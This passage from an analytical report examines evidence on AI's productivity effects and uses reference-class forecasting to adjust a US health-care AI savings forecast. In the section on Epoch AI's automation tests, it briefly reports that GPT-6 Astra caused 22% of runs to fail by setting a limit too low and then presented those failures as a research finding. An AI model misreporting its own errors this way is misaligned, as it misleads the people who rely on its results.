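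Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that take two hours each, and AI halves the time for four of them. AI saves four of the 20 hours, or 20%. If the programmer keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, the trial covers only 14 hours of work, and the measured saving is one hour, or 7%. METR concludes that the true saving is probably larger than its estimates. It also thinks programmers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it has only weak evidence of how much faster.

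### Danish pay and hours

People can work faster on individual tasks without any change in their pay or working hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed useful, such as teaching, accounting and programming, and matched the answers to official records. Users reported saving about 3% of their time. In the first version of the study, from spring 2025, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. In an updated version, they again found no effect two years after chatbots arrived, this time ruling out effects larger than 2%.

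A 3% rise in pay would have been visible in the records, so workers did not receive the whole gain as wages. They didn't work fewer hours either. They may have done more or better work, which the records don't measure, or overestimated how much time they saved, as METR's programmers did. The study covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were common.

Young workers may be the exception. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but employers that had adopted AI did not account for it, so the decline may have another cause, such as weaker demand.

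### What firms report

*Firm Data on AI*, a working paper from February 2026 by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year. That is several times Acemoglu's estimate and a third of Goldman's.

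Light use probably explains much of this. In a review mostly finished in June 2026, Federal Reserve economists found that most American firms used AI only a little or not at all (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, divides firms into those that haven't really started, those spending staff time on AI without results, and perhaps 10% that have made large gains (reported in 冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*).

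The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly credit AI when they discuss productivity with investors. These statements are weaker evidence than an anonymous survey, because executives have a reason to tell shareholders that an expensive purchase is working.

### American productivity since 2019

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve, argued that the long-awaited productivity gains had begun. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports his claim that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as the economy entered a "harvest phase".

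The latest figures offer only weak support for this, because quarterly figures vary a lot and these have already been revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, shows output per hour outside farming growing at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. The bureau's first estimate for that quarter was 3.6%. It also raised its estimate of growth over the year to that quarter from 2.1%, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, to 2.4%. That revision of 0.3 points is more than four times the effect that Acemoglu expects AI to have in a year.

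Longer periods are more informative. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. The faster growth began three years before ChatGPT's release, and growth over the past year has been almost the same as the average since 2019. Carollo and colleagues also think that the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI.

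Output per hour can also rise because firms use their existing workers and equipment harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of TFP that removes this effect. It grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Estimates of TFP for a single year are rough, and they miss investment in know-how, as the J-curve implies. Still, if firms across the economy were already getting large net savings from AI, TFP growth should have been well above zero.

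Furman guessed in July 2026 that AI might have added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019. If that is right, AI has already produced about two-fifths of the 1.2% that Acemoglu's inputs imply for the decade to 2034. Acemoglu's forecast would then be too low, though the gain so far would still be far short of Goldman's. Furman forecasts that AI will help lift productivity growth from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year.

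### Growth from building data centres

AI has had a clearer effect on spending than on productivity. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates American investment in data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this investment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP.

Most data-centre equipment comes from abroad. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and imports $75 million of that in chips and other hardware, investment rises by $100 million but GDP by only $25 million. Furman estimated on 9 November, using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, that the building boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%. The total was about 0.6% including the extra spending by households made richer by the accompanying rise in share prices.

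A year earlier Furman had calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. He added up the parts of GDP and did not estimate what would have happened without that investment, but some people took the figure to mean that the economy would not have grown without AI. Furman noted at the time that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and growth elsewhere in the economy might have made up about half the difference.

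Neither estimate is a good guide to savings. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later uses it for useful work. Furman left AI's direct effect on productivity out of the calculation, and described the signs of it so far as "debatable and not large". Under the same model, growth would be about half a point lower in the following year if the building boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, even if AI kept saving workers as much time as before.

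## Using the record to forecast savings from AI

Reference class forecasting uses the outcomes of similar past projects to estimate how a new one will turn out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in the 1970s because people who plan from the details of their own project tend to overlook the ways it could go wrong. The forecaster chooses a **reference class**, a set of similar past cases with known outcomes, and looks at how widely the outcomes vary. The forecaster then starts from the middle outcome and adjusts it for whatever makes the new case different.

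Kahneman and Tversky suggested a formula for the adjustment:

- Adjusted forecast = class average + *r* × (own estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between earlier estimates and actual results. Suppose similar projects achieved 35% of their forecast savings on average, and a team expects to achieve 100%. If such estimates have had no predictive value, *r* is 0 and the forecast stays at 35%. If *r* is 0.3, the forecast rises to about 55%.

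Choosing a reference class of past technologies takes judgement. An AI scribe resembles electronic records, which often failed to cut hospitals' costs, but it also resembles the software that reduced the need for medical typists. Broadening the class adds cases but leaves them with less in common. It helps to try several classes and see how much the forecast changes.

### Forecasts and outcomes

| Case | Forecast | Outcome | Realization ratio | Main cause of the gap |
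|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcodes, payroll savings per store | About $100,000 a year | $36,500 a year | 0.37 | Most price stickers stayed |
| Barcodes, all savings by 1997 | 1.12% of sales | About 5.7% of sales | No fair ratio | Forecast left out inventory savings |
| US productivity growth after 2004 | 2.6% a year | 1.3% a year | 0.5 (rough) | Forecasters treated a one-time gain as permanent |
| Cash machines | Up to 75% fewer tellers | 38% fewer per urban branch | 0.5 per branch | Machines replaced less of the work; banks also opened branches |
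| Home insulation, Michigan | 56m British thermal units a year | 17m | 0.30 | Faulty computer model |
| Home insulation, Illinois | Model's projection for each home | 51% of projection | 0.51 | Faulty model, uneven workmanship |
| Video visits | Lower spending, no amount | $45 more per user a year | No fair ratio | Most visits were extra |
| Electronic billing | $8.9bn–$20.5bn a year | Nobody measured it | No fair ratio | No counterfactual |
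| Electronic records in hospitals | About 12% lower costs | 3–4% lower in IT-rich areas, up to 4% higher elsewhere | About 0.33; below zero elsewhere | Favourable studies only, scarce skills |
| HITECH Act | 0.3% lower health spending | Too small to detect | No fair ratio | Unknown |
| England's care records | £5.8bn over their lifetime | £0.5bn by 2012 | No fair ratio | Late delivery, no original forecast |
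| England's health service email | £348m over its lifetime | £278m by 2012 | No fair ratio | Lifetime not over |
| Canada's Phoenix payroll | C$70m saved a year | Large extra costs every year | Below zero | Untested software, lost staff |
| Australia's Robodebt | A$4.7bn | A$406m before costs | 0.09 | Unlawful calculation |
| Programmers using AI, early 2025 | 24% less time | 19% more time | Below zero | Programmers misjudged the tools |

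It is too early to score the largest AI forecasts, including the British government's £45 billion and the estimates by Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs.

The table contains ten ratios if the two groups of hospitals are counted separately. Three are below zero, the highest is 0.51 and the median is about 0.3. Barcodes by the late 1990s are the clearest case of a forecast that was too low, but no fair ratio can be calculated for them.

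The median is only a rough guide, since the ten ratios mix money, time, energy and national output. Most of them also measure what happened to people who used the technology. A forecast for a whole country needs a further discount for slow adoption and for savings that don't reduce a budget.

### Missing successes

These cases probably overrepresent failures, because auditors and royal commissions investigate disasters, and few people pay for a study of an email service that works. Suppose 20 of 100 projects fail, and researchers publish studies of half the failures but only one in 20 of the successes. A reader who relies on those studies would see ten failures and four successes, and conclude that 71% of projects fail.

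Vendors and consultants create the opposite bias by publicising their successes, which is why the evidence for electronic records looked so good in 2005.

The most trustworthy cases are those where researchers chose whom to study without knowing the result, such as the trials of insulation and of AI for programmers. Two of the ten ratios come from public scandals, Phoenix and Robodebt, and leaving them out raises the median only to about 0.35. A third therefore seems a reasonable starting point, though it may be somewhat low because nobody has measured the successes that drew little attention.

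### Studies that scored many forecasts at once

Forecasters can also reduce selection bias by scoring every forecast in an old report. McKinsey did this for one of its own reports. In 2011 it had estimated how much value five sectors could gain from "big data", the analysis of very large data sets. In *The Age of Analytics* (2016), it estimated how much of that value the sectors had captured.

| Sector | Share of potential captured by 2016 |
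|---|---|
| Services using location data | 50–60% |
| US retail | 30–40% |
| Manufacturing | 20–30% |
| European public sector | 10–20% |
| US health care | 10–20% |

The ranking fits the other cases, although the percentages are McKinsey's own estimates and five years is a short time. Location services were built around the data and had little existing work to reorganise, while hospitals and governments had a great deal. The health care figure is especially relevant because the 2011 potential was about $300 billion a year, close to what McKinsey's consultants and David Cutler forecast for AI in 2023.

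Other researchers have scored forecasts about technology in general, with very different results.

| Study | Forecasts | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology | Event happened close to the forecast date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts, ten or more years ahead | Same | 35% overall |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | Working system existed anywhere by 2020 | Average score of 0.76 |

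Much of the difference comes from how the studies scored forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) allowed an error of 30% of the forecast period, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) accepted any date up to 2020 and gave partial credit. It considered only whether someone had built and tested a working system, put one on sale or started using one, and deliberately ignored how widely armies had adopted it.

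Savings are much harder to forecast than the technology itself, because they also depend on adoption and on what users do afterwards. In Mullins's sample, 37% of forecasts about technology succeeded, compared with only 18% of those about the economy. More than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, a relatively weak method, which may explain part of the gap. But *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) also found that, in much older American predictions, forecasts of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself.

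A forecast's accuracy also depends on its method. In Mullins's sample, extrapolating measured trends succeeded 48% of the time and asking experts 16%, although all the expert forecasts in that comparison came from a single 1964 report. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

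Mullins and Fye et al. both found that predicted events happened early about as often as late, so technology forecasters are not always too optimistic about dates. The ratios in the first table are all below 1, so forecasters seem to be too optimistic when they estimate how much money a working technology will save.

These studies score only the predictions people made, not the developments they failed to predict. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own work. People forecasting savings can likewise leave a benefit out of their total, as they did with barcodes.

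### How AI may differ

A good reason to expect more from AI is that it can do some of its own implementation. It could clean up old data, connect systems and train staff, all of which made earlier projects expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested something close to this by giving models its own staff's work and grading the results as it would an employee's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) reported that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but every piece of work would still have needed revision or been rejected.

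The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that needed judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A hospital that let AI redesign its work would risk the same kind of mistake.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

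An AI that scores 82% may save less than 82% of the labour, because somebody has to find and fix its mistakes. Suppose a task takes an employee 60 minutes, checking an AI draft takes 15 and repairing a bad one takes 40. If every draft needs repair, AI saves five minutes. If only a quarter need it, AI saves 35 minutes on average. Savings can therefore stay small while models improve, then grow quickly once most drafts are acceptable. Epoch has already reached that point with basic charts, and now partly automates them. But better models can't resolve every cause of delay, such as the need for Canada's officials and unions to agree on simpler pay rules.

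AI also spreads through computers and phones that people already own. Two years after the first barcode sale, American stores had only 78 scanner installations, while about 70% of firms in a recent four-country survey already used AI. This is a strong reason to forecast faster adoption but a weaker reason to forecast savings, since most of those firms had seen no effect on productivity.

A firm that subscribes to an AI service can switch to a better model with little new equipment, whereas a supermarket that bought a poor scanner in 1976 had to replace it to get a better one. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% of projects at the test's release to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. Better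 supporting software contributed to the increase, and AI still failed about five projects in six. Even so, few earlier technologies improved so much so soon after people bought them, which probably justifies forecasting a higher effect per user than the reference class suggests.

Experts have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 specialists and superforecasters. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and finds that the two groups did about equally well overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than both groups expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated the scores more.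 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had expected in 2035 and specialists in 2030.

Later forecasts were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for 2025 with the results. Forecasters expected AI to solve 40% of a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it solved 40.7%. They expected it to score 60% on simple computer tasks, and it scored 72.6%. Their largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

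When AI reaches milestones earlier than forecast, that is a reason to raise estimates of the share of tasks it can do, but it doesn't show that savings forecasts are too low. While forecasters were underestimating AI's test scores, the programmers in METR's study were overestimating how much time AI would save them. Both errors fit Wise's finding that a technology's effects are harder to predict than the technology itself.

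### Adjusting a $200 billion to $360 billion forecast

The example below starts from the 2023 forecast that AI could save American health care $200 billion to $360 billion a year. It estimates, in 2019 dollars, how much lower annual spending would be with AI than without it about ten years after the forecast. The low, middle and high values come from earlier technologies and are not yet adjusted for AI's advantages.

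| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 30% | 55% | 90% |
| Effect per user, as a share of forecast | 10% | 35% | 100% |
| Share of saving that reaches those who pay | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Share left after extra use | 40% | 75% | 95% |
| **Share of forecast remaining** | **0.2%** | **7%** | **68%** |
| **Yearly saving** | **$0.5bn–$0.9bn** | **$14bn–$26bn** | **$137bn–$246bn** |

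The reasons for the values are:

- **Adoption.** Just under a third of supermarkets had scanners after ten years. The middle value averages CBO's forecasts of how many hospitals (45%) and doctors (65%) would have had full electronic records by 2019 without a subsidy. With the subsidy, more than 90% of both adopted them.
- **Effect per user.** The middle value is the median from the reference class without the two scandals. The high value assumes that AI does as well as barcodes eventually did on cashiers' time and price stickers. Some hospitals and programmers lost time or money, so 10% is not the worst possible result.
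- **Share that reaches payers.** Only 17% of the British civil service's estimated AI savings would reduce costs. In the American forecast, insurers' own savings make up about half of the total, so the middle value assumes that they pass these on while hospitals and doctors keep theirs. The high value assumes that insurers also bargain for 60% of what hospitals and doctors save.
- **Extra use.** Household energy studies mostly found that greater use cancelled 5–25% of the expected saving, and Saunders estimated about 60% for American producers.

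The low and high results assume that every step goes badly or every step goes well, which is unlikely unless a common cause, such as weak competition, affects them all. The next table changes one step at a time and keeps the others at their middle values. It starts from the forecast's midpoint of $280 billion, which gives a result of $20 billion when every step is at its middle value.

| Step changed | Result with low value | Result with high value | Difference |
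|---|---|---|---|
| Effect per user | $6bn | $58bn | $52bn |
| Share that reaches payers | $8bn | $32bn | $24bn |
| Adoption | $11bn | $33bn | $22bn |
| Extra use | $11bn | $26bn | $15bn |
| Original forecast ($200bn or $360bn) | $14bn | $26bn | $12bn |

The effect per user matters most, partly because its range is so wide, but it would still matter most if its range were 20–70%. The original forecast matters least, so refining it would help much less than measuring what AI does for the hospitals that use it.

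Randomised trials are the best way to measure that effect, and AI may help where nobody has run one. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the published plans of economic studies, almost all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the results. On the newest studies, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 from always guessing the average result of the other studies. Such forecasts could provide a better starting value than expert opinion. They would be less useful for predicting whether a hospital will cut its budget, which trials rarely measure.

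In the middle case, adjusting for adoption and effect per user leaves 19% of the forecast saving. That is within the 10–20% that McKinsey estimated American health care had captured from big data, although McKinsey's figure covers five years, not ten. The remaining steps reduce the saving further because they count only lower spending.

If AI's advantages raise adoption to 80% and the effect per user to 50%, the share remaining doubles to 15%, or $30 billion to $54 billion a year. Better software does not change who keeps the savings, and it may increase extra use.

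Licences and setup cost the same even if the software delivers less than promised, so the result could be worse. The forecasters expected projects to pay for themselves in 12 to 18 months, but at 35% of the promised effect, payback would take about three to four years.

A small increase in billing could also erase the whole saving. The middle result of $20 billion is about 0.5% of the $3.8 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2019. Insurers estimated that more intensive coding added nearly two percentage points to hospital costs per member in a single year. Hospitals account for about 30% of health spending, so one year of the same increase across all payers would cancel the middle saving. AI probably caused only part of the increase that insurers reported.

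### What a checkable forecast must state

Mullins could verify only 435 of 761 forecasts, even after excluding the vaguest. Some referred to "developing countries" without naming them, and others gave city populations without specifying the city's boundaries. Savings forecasts have similar gaps. To make one checkable, the forecaster should state:

- **The type of saving.** The forecast should specify whether it covers staff time, a budget or society's resources, whether the amount is gross or net, and in which year's prices.
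- **A date.** Without one, the saving can always arrive later.
- **Potential or prediction.** A prediction needs a range and a probability, such as an 80% chance that the saving falls between two amounts.
- **The counterfactual.** This includes the technology that people would have bought anyway.
- **Who uses it and who gains.** "Adoption" should mean a defined level of use, and the forecast should name whose spending will fall.
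- **A value for each step.** If the total turns out wrong, an evaluator can then see whether adoption, the effect per user or extra use was responsible.
- **All the costs.** Implementation costs belong here as well as running costs.
- **The test.** The forecaster should name the data, choose an independent evaluator and say what result would count as failure.

A forecast that AI scribes "could save billions" meets none of these requirements. An invented forecast that meets most of them might read: "By December 2030, hospitals that we randomly choose to receive AI scribes in 2027 will spend 1% less per patient on medical staff, net of licence and training costs, than hospitals that have to wait. We put an 80% chance on a result between a 0.5% increase and a 2% reduction. If the hospitals with scribes do not spend less, the forecast has failed."
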